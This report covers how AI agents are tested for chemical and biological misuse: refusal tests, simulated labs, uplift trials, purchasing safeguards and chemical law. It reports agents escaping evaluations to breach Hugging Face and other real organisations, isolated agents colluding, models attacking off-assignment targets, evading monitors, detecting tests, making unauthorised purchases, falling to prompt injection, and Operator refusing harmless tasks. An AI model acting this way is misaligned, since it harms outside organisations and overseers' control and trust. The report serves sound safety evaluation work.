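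Boiko and colleagues tested their agent for misuse without doing any lab work. They gave it 11 prompts asking for controlled drugs or known chemical weapons. In four cases (36%), it proposed a synthesis and then looked for instructions for carrying it out. It refused five requests after a web search and two immediately. The researchers called the 36% figure alarming and warned that determined users could get around some of the refusals.

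With only 11 prompts, one different answer would have changed the 36% figure by nine percentage points. The prompts covered both drugs and weapons, so the figure is not a rate for chemical weapons alone. Nobody carried out the four procedures, so the test measured the agent's willingness to plan these syntheses but not its competence at them.

In five of the seven cases, the agent used its search tool before it refused. This did no harm because it only read web pages. But an agent with a working order form could place an order before refusing, so evaluators can't rely on refusals to keep a test safe.

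*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, the version of the study that *Nature* published in December 2023, adds a good example of a simulated laboratory. The researchers took two collections of real results in which chemists had recorded the yield for every combination of reaction conditions. The agent chose a combination, and the "laboratory" simply looked up the yield. It had up to 20 attempts to find the best conditions, enough to try about 5% of the combinations in one collection and 7% in the other. The researchers scored each attempt with a measure called normalised advantage:

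normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (highest yield − average yield)

A score of 1 means the agent found the best conditions, and a score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, for example, an attempt that yields 65% scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored higher than a standard optimisation algorithm, and its scores rose over successive attempts, which suggests that it was learning from the results. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-4's training data included the results, but they thought this less likely because its first guesses were poor.

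A lookup table is about as safe as a chemistry test can be, because the worst choice only returns a low number. But it contains only results that chemists have already recorded, so it can't show how an agent would respond to a blocked tube, a mislabelled bottle or a mixture that overheats, problems that tacit knowledge helps to solve.

The purchasing demonstration in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* came closer to obtaining real chemicals. A red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools that could search the literature, look up molecular structures, suggest modified molecules and check whether a commercial catalogue sold them. GPT-4 was asked to start from a harmless leukaemia drug, find a compound with similar properties, modify it so that no patent covered it, and buy it. It found alternatives that were for sale. OpenAI warned that the same approach could work from a dangerous compound, but reported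 no test of that.

The red-teamer then tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red-teamer's home. OpenAI couldn't establish why, and one order is little evidence about suppliers in general. But it does show how easily a test of whether a model can find a product can lead to a real purchase.

| Study | What the software did | What happened physically | What remained untested |
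|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSyn, 2022 | Proposed 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity | Nothing | Whether anyone could make the molecules, and whether they were toxic |
| GPT-4 purchasing demonstration, 2023 | Found compounds for sale that were related to a leukaemia drug | One compound reached the tester's home | Buying a dangerous compound; making anything from a purchase |
| Coscientist, 2023 | Planned two harmless reactions and answered 11 misuse prompts | A robot carried out the harmless reactions | Whether the misuse plans would work, and whether anyone could get the ingredients |

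Together, these studies cover design, purchase and synthesis, but they don't demonstrate a complete route to a weapon. They used different software and different chemicals, and none of them tested the connections between the stages. The only one that involved designing poisons was done entirely on a computer.

### Building a closed test environment

An evaluator could now repeat the purchasing task with an imitation catalogue and an order page that confirms orders but sends them to no one. The agent would have no card number, no supplier account and no email address that works outside the test. It would read stored copies of papers instead of using the live web, or its network would allow connections only to a short list of approved addresses. An imitation instrument would accept commands and return recorded measurements, as Coscientist's lookup table did.

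If a task does need something from outside, a person should approve the exact request before it leaves the test environment. Approving the agent's general plan isn't enough. For example, the textile company's manager might approve "order the dye ingredients" without knowing which ingredients the agent will choose.

Logs let evaluators reconstruct what happened. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends recording the agent's original goal, its plan and later revisions, every tool call and the permissions behind it, attempts to contact outside services or people, and each human approval or refusal, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a dangerous plan. The article is about biology, but the same list applies to chemistry. Logs help most if someone reads them during the test, because once an order has gone out, its record can only help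 with the next test.

A weakness of imitations is that a model may pick up clues about the test. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, each set of five candidates contained exactly one that worked, and the model was not supposed to know this. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of Astra had worked it out from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". An obviously fake supplier on a chemical order page could reveal a test just as easily. If the agent behaves more cautiously because it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is.

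Leaks in the other direction are more serious. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

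The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The incidents dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw related behaviour in September, but it caused no damage. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers, but it had simulated every target, so the attacks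 reached no real system.

These incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests, which give models tools for attacking computers and reasons to use them. None involved a chemical order or a laboratory instrument, and an agent planning a dye synthesis has much less reason to probe a network. But the same general-purpose models can run chemistry agents, and the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents could happen in any field. A chemistry evaluator could accidentally leave a live supplier account in a test as easily as a cybersecurity evaluator could leave a connection open.

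Direct evidence also shows that isolation software alone may not contain a model. OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in components modelled on ones that help isolate OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, compared with 1 of 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that further layers of protection surround these components, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could escape in practice, but it does mean that an evaluator should not rely on a single such component.

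OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with stricter controls on training and evaluation. For Astra, it monitors all work that involves tools and alerts people who can stop the work. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

In a closed test environment for chemistry, the most dependable safeguard is probably to leave out tools and access that an agent could misuse, as in OpenAI's "System Architecture" safeguard. An agent that gets past a network restriction then has no money or account to buy chemicals with, unless it finds them elsewhere. Leaving out a robot is an even better safeguard than withholding a password. Isolation then only has to keep the agent away from other people's accounts and machines.

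### Would the plan work?

Bajema and Zarka's doubts about designs on paper could apply to all these tests, because a plausible plan may fail when someone tries it. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal describes a "huge gap" between predicting a molecule with useful properties and synthesising it, confirming its structure and measuring how it behaves. She argues that even known chemical weapons are difficult to make and handle, and that new ones would be harder because nobody has studied their properties.

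Drug designers have the same difficulty with harmless molecules. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) describes synthesis as a continuing limitation of AI-designed molecules, many of which are so hard to make that older search methods remain more practical. A high score can hide the same problem, as a 2026 result from biology shows. One of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had seen receive full credit on a difficult design task, but according to OpenAI, SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and couldn't say whether it would work in practice.

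The objection is right about individual plans, and it is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model can help produce a weapon. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the scores, partly because the gap is narrowing. According to the same 2025 paper on molecular design, researchers published more experimentally confirmed cases of AI-designed molecules in 2024 than in all previous years combined.

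A paper test can also make a model look less useful than it is. Graders usually judge a plan once, whereas a person in a laboratory can describe what went wrong and ask for a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that current models can give this kind of help in real time, over video and audio. Someone with a flawed first plan and good troubleshooting help might get further than someone with a better plan and no help afterwards. How much further is unknown, and a text-only test can't measure it.

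Paper tests are therefore more useful for ruling abilities out than for confirming them. If a model that doesn't refuse requests still can't produce a credible chemical plan with good tools and a lot of expert effort, that is fairly reassuring. If it can, the developer has a reason to add safeguards but still doesn't know how often such plans succeed, because measuring that requires real equipment and a harmless stand-in.

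### What developers' reports leave out

A reassuring result can be trusted only if the test was sound, and outsiders usually have to judge the test from the developer's own report. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological exam should explain, including the number of questions, how answers were marked, the exact version of the model and how well human experts did. Reed and colleagues applied it to three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, those on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

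Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were met, fully or in part, by at least one of the three reports, so each company could improve by copying the others. The Gemini report, for example, gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. The comparison is less certain on one test because the experts took it in a harder format than Gemini did.

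None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, which is a particular problem for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions about biological weapons, so a reader can't tell whether it tested memory or planning. None fully described the prompts, tools and number of attempts that evaluators used to bring out the model's abilities, so a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it. None stated in advance what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion.

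Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed question about a chemical weapon could be dangerous to publish. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts of an example, or showing everything to an independent reviewer who can vouch for it publicly. They acknowledge that their findings cover only three reports, that some of their judgements are debatable and that reporting seems to be getting more detailed. Their review excludes red-teaming and uplift studies, which have heavily influenced recent decisions.

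STREAM's checklist covers which safeguards were active in the model during a test, but it has no item for the accounts, networks and instruments the model could reach, which matter when testing agents. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria without revealing whether an order page used in the test was real. This information would be easy to publish, because saying that a test contained no payment details or supplier accounts would not help an attacker.

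## When can an evaluation use a real laboratory?

Written tests can't establish how often a credible plan would work, so some evaluators want people or machines to carry out AI-assisted work with real equipment. Interest in such tests has grown as the results of written tests have become less reassuring. When models scored below experts, a developer could argue that they were too weak to help much. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the organisers of a large laboratory trial. A developer can't use a score that high to rule out danger, but the score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to do the work.

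A physical test can measure more directly how much a model helps people with dangerous chemistry. Evaluators can't ask people to make a chemical weapon, so they substitute a harmless substance or task that demands similar skills. If people do much better at the substitute with a model than without one, the model would probably also help with the dangerous task. The strength of that conclusion depends on how similar the two tasks are.

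### What makes a good stand-in

A well-documented example from biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether AI models help novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a virus. They worked with a type of virus that does not cause disease, a harmless strain of bacteria for copying the DNA, and cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically and chemically separate, so completing all of them did not amount to making a dangerous virus.

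The same reasoning suggests five requirements for a chemistry stand-in, most of which are harder to meet than in biology.

| Requirement | How the biology trial approached it | Why chemistry is harder |
|---|---|---|
| It needs similar skills | Participants used standard techniques for working with viruses | Part of the skill may be handling a hazard that a safe task leaves out |
| It is safe at every step | Harmless virus and bacteria; screened cells | A harmless product may need toxic ingredients or create dangerous by-products |
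| It is far from a dangerous product | Separate tasks that did not add up to one | Harmless and dangerous molecules can share much of the same chemistry |
| Its result is measurable | Staff counted living cells, checked DNA sequences and measured the amount of virus | Staff must confirm the product's identity and purity as well as its amount |
| It is neither too easy nor too hard | Pilot tests, which proved too optimistic | Evaluators have little data on how novices perform |

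The first three requirements are hard to meet together. A biologist can often replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one and keep most of the techniques, because much of the danger lies in the virus itself. In chemistry, the danger is often part of what makes the work difficult. A chemist has to contain a highly toxic ingredient at every step and control any reaction that releases a lot of heat. If evaluators have someone make a blue dye instead, they can still test whether that person can follow a long procedure, purify a product and confirm what it is. But they learn little about whether the person could handle a poison without being injured, so success with the dye may overstate the person's ability.

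Evaluators could make the test more realistic by choosing a close chemical relative of a warfare agent. But participants would then practise part of the real process, and the trial's records could become partial instructions for someone else. The knowledge gained from making the relative might be dangerous even if the chemical itself were fairly safe.

A reasonable compromise is to use several unrelated stand-ins, each testing a different skill. One task could test purification, another temperature control and a third the ability to find out why a harmless reaction failed. The drawback is that participants never have to combine these skills. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their trial, where participants completed separate steps but never combined them into one working procedure.

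### The largest trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, so that any later difference between the groups was more likely to come from access to AI. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial's safety depended on choosing harmless tasks.

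All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no scientific instruction. They had to find a method themselves and choose ingredients from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious hindrance or a substantial help.

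The results for individual tasks hint at a benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

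Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers later used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks, which included measuring liquids accurately and a test for RNA. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value for no effect. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the true value was above 1. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the trial did not establish one. The estimate applies to a single task, so it doesn't mean that 1.4 times as many people could make a virus.

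The trial was too small for the difficulty of its tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone designing a chemistry trial would face the same problem, and a pilot with a few participants might not reveal it.

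Records of participants' activity help explain the small effect. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and ingredients. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work in a laboratory conveys things that written advice does not. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph.

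METR suggests that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, since many people take time to learn how to use them well. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to obtain them. The trial is a useful measure of how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but it does not set an upper limit on how much today's models could help novices or experts.

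The trial still changed some people's views. Before the results came out, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

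The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more worrying findings, but with less detail. It describes AI-written laboratory procedures as feasible in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes another of its conclusions, that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is compatible with Hong's trial, because some people also succeeded without AI. A reader needs the success rate of a comparison group to know how much the model contributed.

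Trials with comparison groups are slow. METR reports that Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. METR therefore proposes running large physical trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker written tests are still a good guide. This would work only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people can download the model.

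### When the model designs the experiment

A physical test can also measure what a model contributes when skilled people do the lab work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 tried to improve a common method of joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. OpenAI ran the project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations on the joining step, and scientists tested them and gave it the results. The scientists used standard prompts and answered only clarifying questions, so that the ideas would come from the model. GPT-5 also proposed changes to the copying step in one separate round.

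The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria, and a smaller part from a new combination of proteins. Many of the most promising reactions did less well when the scientists repeated them, so a single good laboratory result is weak evidence. The 79-fold gain does not measure uplift, because no comparison group tried to improve the same method without the model.

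OpenAI describes three main controls: a harmless biological system, a narrow task and evaluation of the model's behaviour to inform its safeguards. Scientists also acted as intermediaries between the model's proposals and the experiments. In a separate test, a robot carried out one of the improved procedures. It achieved nearly the same relative improvement as people did, but produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. Small differences in handling can greatly affect results even when the instructions are the same.

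The experiments by Hong's team and by Red Queen Bio were about biology, and so was *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small study funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory. There seems to be no comparable published trial in which novices attempt chemistry with and without AI.

The closest example in chemistry tested a model working with experts. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a three-month project in which GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI system connected to an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research ideas, and human chemists picked four from near the top. One of the four ideas aimed to improve a known reaction for making drug-like molecules. After 10,080 small reactions, the average yield under the improved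 conditions was 25.2%, up from 16.6%. Chemists then repeated the work by hand at a larger scale, and the yield rose for 11 of the 14 pairs of ingredients they tried.

The project used no toxins or chemical weapons, and the system was built to refuse harmful requests. Chemists chose which ideas to test in the laboratory, reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent they feared might react with some of the other ingredients. The system had proposed a questionable step even though the goal was harmless, and someone with chemical knowledge had to catch it.

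OpenAI cautions against treating the project as evidence that the system could help with harmful chemistry, which the project did not test. The result does show that a current model can contribute usefully to practical chemistry with expert supervision and specialised equipment. It does not show how much the same model would help a novice, or how well the chemists would have done without it.

### How much of a barrier is hands-on skill?

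The value of physical tests depends partly on how hard it is to learn laboratory work from words. If a good explanation is enough, a credible written plan is already a serious warning, but if the work requires long practice, a model could score highly on every written test and still be of little use to a beginner.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey make the case for taking written instructions seriously. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, people can break a technical project into tasks that a model can describe, including many that assessors assume only an experienced person could teach.

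Brent and McKelvey take their main historical case from chemistry. In 2011, a Norwegian extremist without scientific training made explosives for an attack after learning from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, explains that he had to adapt to practical constraints and solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider what he did more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology involved in working with animal viruses. They conclude that motivation and persistence can replace formal training, and that AI models can now supply much of the guidance.

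This is good evidence that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier, and it applies more directly to chemistry than most of the biological evidence does. But one person's success doesn't show how likely success is, because people who try and fail usually leave no public record. Explosives also differ from toxic chemicals in what can go wrong and what equipment is needed.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the exercise can't show whether a novice would succeed.

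The opposing argument is that instructions leave out too much. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to a Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. Its staff had detailed procedures and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, but they took five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside them, and the staff then needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site. She argues that novices with AI-written instructions should struggle more than these trained staff did.

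However, the Soviet staff had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is much harder than making a small amount in a laboratory. Someone who wants to poison a few people may not need a factory or a large organisation. The Soviet case is therefore strongest as evidence against claims that AI makes large weapons programmes easy, and it offers less reassurance about small-scale chemistry.

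Part of the dispute arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates physical skills, such as muscle memory for pipetting, from unwritten tips that an expert could put into words if asked. AI should help much more with the tips. The paper also suggests that AI could reduce the need to bring together experts from different fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful, because she believes teams develop shared knowledge that no single member has and that disappears when the team breaks up.

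Hong's trial offers some support to each side. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which fits Brent and McKelvey's argument. Experts had expected this to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. But very few people in either group completed the core sequence, even though someone else had stocked the laboratory. This fits the argument that separate skills are hard to combine into a finished product.

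For chemistry, it is sensible to treat the need for hands-on skill as a barrier that slows people down and causes many to fail, but not to rely on it to stop a determined person. The strength of this barrier probably varies a lot between substances. Evaluators could learn more from running a few harmless chemistry tasks with different demands than from arguing further about tacit knowledge in general.

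### Entering the laboratory in stages

One proposal for self-driving laboratories would require a model to pass two digital stages before it can influence real equipment. Evaluators would first use written scenarios and hostile prompts to check whether the model recognises hazards, judges toxicity sensibly and refuses dangerous requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

A model that passed would move to a simulated laboratory, where it would have to plan and revise a whole experiment. The evaluators would reward it for a high yield or a pure product and watch whether it exceeded the equipment's limits to get one, because a model that handles hazards well in a written exam may behave differently when caution lowers its score. They would also hide some information or simulate a fault.

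Only then would the model work with real materials, and only on low-risk tasks, such as spending a day or two finding out how to dissolve more of a non-toxic compound in water. The evaluators would compare the model's predicted safety margins with the instruments' measurements, and would stop the test if there was a large mismatch or if the model invented sensor readings. If the model passed, monitoring would continue after the laboratory began to use it, since new equipment or a different batch of ingredients could cause problems that the earlier stages had not revealed.

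This is only a proposal, without experimental results, and it assumes that the model does not hide its abilities. One suggested check is to give the model similar harmless and harmful tasks and look for suspicious differences in performance. If the model did worse on the harmful task, evaluators would have to determine whether it was refusing, hiding its abilities or facing a harder task.

A more basic difficulty is that the stages test whether a model is safe to use, while many evaluations try to find out how dangerous it could be. Excluding every model that gives dangerous answers would exclude some of the models that evaluators most need to study. For an uplift trial with a harmless stand-in, it makes more sense to use the early stages to decide what the model is allowed to do. A model that fails them could still advise a supervised person on making a dye, but it would not be allowed to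 control a robot.

### Permission to make a controlled substance

Stand-ins are usually the only realistic choice, for both legal and safety reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention places its strictest controls on Schedule 1 chemicals, and states may permit their production only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The permission a laboratory needs also depends on national law. In the UK, for example, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a licence to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical. Controlled drugs come under different laws, and US researchers who work with them generally need to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. A laboratory's existing permission for one project may not cover an AI evaluation.

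An evaluator who argues that measuring AI uplift is research would still have to justify making the dangerous substance, which is difficult if they could answer most of the same questions with a harmless one. Asking novices to make it would be even harder to defend. Choosing an unlisted toxic chemical would not avoid the problem, because the treaty covers those too.

Institutional review is required in addition to any government licence, because a licence doesn't make it ethical to expose a novice to a poison. For Hong's trial, an ethics board approved the protocol and every later change, and participants gave written consent. The project also had a biosafety committee. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. These reviews deal with the treatment of participants, the safety of the materials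 and the possible misuse of the results.

A chemistry trial with a stand-in would need similar reviews, with chemical safety specialists in place of the biosafety committee. The specialists would have to examine likely mistakes as well as the intended procedure, because a novice following bad AI advice may mix things that no competent chemist would. The organisers can reduce this risk by stocking only materials they have checked in advance, including for dangerous combinations. Hong and colleagues also supplied the materials for their trial, so participants could choose the wrong ingredient but never had to deal with a supplier.

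## What stops an AI agent from buying dangerous chemicals?

Outside such a trial, someone has to obtain the ingredients, and an agent that can use a web browser can do much of that work. Suppose the textile company gives its agent a goal, a budget and a company computer. The agent concludes that the new dye needs a precursor that some factories use every day, but the chemical is toxic and the law controls who may have it. The agent starts an order on a supplier's website.

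### From the request to the delivery

The model's training may lead it to refuse to order a chemical that it recognises as regulated. But this requires information about the chemical's legal status in the company's country, and a request for a better dye gives the model little reason to check.

A ban on purchases needs less judgement. The developer can forbid whole categories of goods or block certain websites, which stay blocked whatever the model concludes about the chemical. The textile company can let its agent fill a basket but not pay.

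If the company lets the agent buy chemicals, the agent should stop at the checkout and ask a person to confirm the order. Almost anyone with the budget will approve a request that shows only a total of £380 for 14 items. A better request would name each chemical, flag any that are controlled and go to a colleague who understands the hazard.

Payment controls are the company's last chance to stop a purchase. It can refuse to give the agent a payment card, limit the card to approved sellers, or require a second employee to authorize the payment. A spending limit alone does little, because a chemical's price is a poor guide to its danger.

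The supplier then decides whether to sell. Many suppliers of laboratory chemicals sell only to organisations with an approved account, and an applicant may have to prove that the organisation exists and has somewhere suitable to use the products. For a controlled chemical, the supplier may also need to see a licence, or a signed statement of what the customer will do with the chemical and who else will receive it. The carrier can add restrictions, such as delivering only to business premises or to a named person. But as the GPT-4 purchasing demonstration showed, asking for a laboratory address doesn't guarantee that the package goes to a laboratory.

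The supplier can also refuse the order and report it to the authorities. A report that comes too late to stop a delivery may still be useful, because each supplier sees only its own sales, while the authorities can compare reports from many suppliers.

Human confirmation is a good defence against a careless agent, because an honest company doesn't want toxic chemicals it didn't mean to order, but a malicious user will approve the order. Refusals can help in both cases, but only if the model's safeguards haven't been removed. In an interview that RAND published in October 2026, the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team found it fairly trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. A supplier's checks still apply when the buyer is dishonest and the model refuses nothing.

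### What developers have tested

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains the closest published example to the textile company's order. Operator was an early agent that used websites by looking at the screen and clicking. In the example, a user asks for two chemicals to be sent to a home address, and Operator declines because it can't help with transactions involving regulated substances. Operator behaved safely in 97% of tests involving transactions in regulated goods. OpenAI gives no separate figure for chemicals and warns that even a perfect score would not guarantee the same performance in real use.

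This caution made Operator less useful. In a standard test, it refused unnecessarily 45% of the time, compared with 10% for the chat model GPT-4o. A later version improved in both safety and usefulness. OpenAI reports that it behaved correctly in every test of illicit and prohibited financial activities, and that its rate of unnecessary refusals in agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%.

For an honest textile company, an agent's mistakes matter more than its refusals. Without safeguards, OpenAI's Operator made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks, and five of them were potentially severe or hard to reverse. One error was ordering the wrong food item. An agent could presumably order the wrong chemical in the same way, with much worse results. OpenAI found that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Across 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should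 have. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Operator's successor always asked before completing a financial transaction, but it asked in only 91% of cases across all actions that needed confirmation.

The card for ChatGPT agent also says that the agent should not carry out transactions for regulated goods. OpenAI's published rules for the agent's users are looser, since they prohibit regulated activities only when the user doesn't follow the law. The agent could therefore refuse an order for a regulated chemical from a textile company that has the right licence and is following the rules.

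A third set of rules binds sellers. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, ban listings for explosives precursors and for highly toxic, corrosive or otherwise acutely hazardous substances. They apply only to OpenAI's own shopping features, so the limits on the agent itself have to prevent purchases on a chemical supplier's website. The policies also exclude several kinds of business that payment networks commonly restrict, such as cryptocurrency sales. Chemicals are not in that group, which suggests OpenAI doesn't expect payment companies to screen for them.

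More recent tests suggest that agents have become better at staying within their authority to spend. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unauthorised transactions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 38.0% of cases without a written policy on when to ask for approval, and in 7.4% with one. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. The tasks were deliberately difficult and didn't involve chemicals, so these figures don't show how often agents spend without authority in normal use. Still, a company would be unwise to rely only on the model asking for approval to prevent an unwanted chemical order.

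Approval can also become out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work, which could include restocking a laboratory. OpenAI gave them sequences of tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without an explicit announcement. The agents overstepped those limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. In a separate test, the agents responded correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed a permission. It would therefore be sensible for permission to buy hazardous materials to expire after one order, so that the agent doesn't have to infer whether it still applies.

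An outsider can also trigger an order by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried this on Astra with goals that included data theft and unauthorised financial transactions. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The textile company's agent reads suppliers' pages all day, so the company needs to check each order even if it trusts the employee who asked for it.

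A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may not refuse it while operating a computer. The Decoder reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, Anthropic saw some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in that setting. Anthropic's tests of malicious agent use now cover coding, computer use and influence campaigns, but the contents list of a system card it published in June 2026 has no separate heading for purchases.

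There seems to be no published test of chemical purchasing alone. In a useful test, evaluators would ask the agent to order both controlled and ordinary chemicals from simulated suppliers, for both licensed and unlicensed customers. They could then report how often the agent placed orders it should have refused, and how often it refused lawful ones.

### What the law requires of suppliers

Several laws may apply to the textile company's order, depending on the chemical, the country and whether the order crosses a border.

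| Rule | Whom it binds | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States directly; people and companies through national law | The purpose of toxic chemicals, and international transfers of scheduled ones |
| Export controls | Exporters | The destination, the recipient and the end use |
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Sellers, online marketplaces and members of the public | Access to explosives precursors |
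| UK Poisons Act 1972 | Sellers and members of the public | Access to explosives precursors and certain poisons |
| US rules on listed chemicals | Companies that handle them | Diversion of chemicals to illegal drug production |
| US chemical-facility programme (lapsed in 2023) | High-risk sites | Security where companies keep dangerous chemicals |

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass criminal laws that hold people and companies in its territory to the treaty's bans. The treaty also lets states transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other member states, and only for the few purposes for which it allows their production. Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a country outside the treaty, the exporting state must require a certificate from that country covering the end use and end users.

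Export controls also cover some chemicals that aren't in the treaty's schedules. The EU's dual-use regulation and the US Export Administration Regulations require licences for many exports of listed weapons precursors. They can also cover an unlisted chemical if the exporter knows it is meant for chemical weapons, or if the government has warned them of that risk. But if the textile company buys from a supplier in its own country, export controls usually don't apply.

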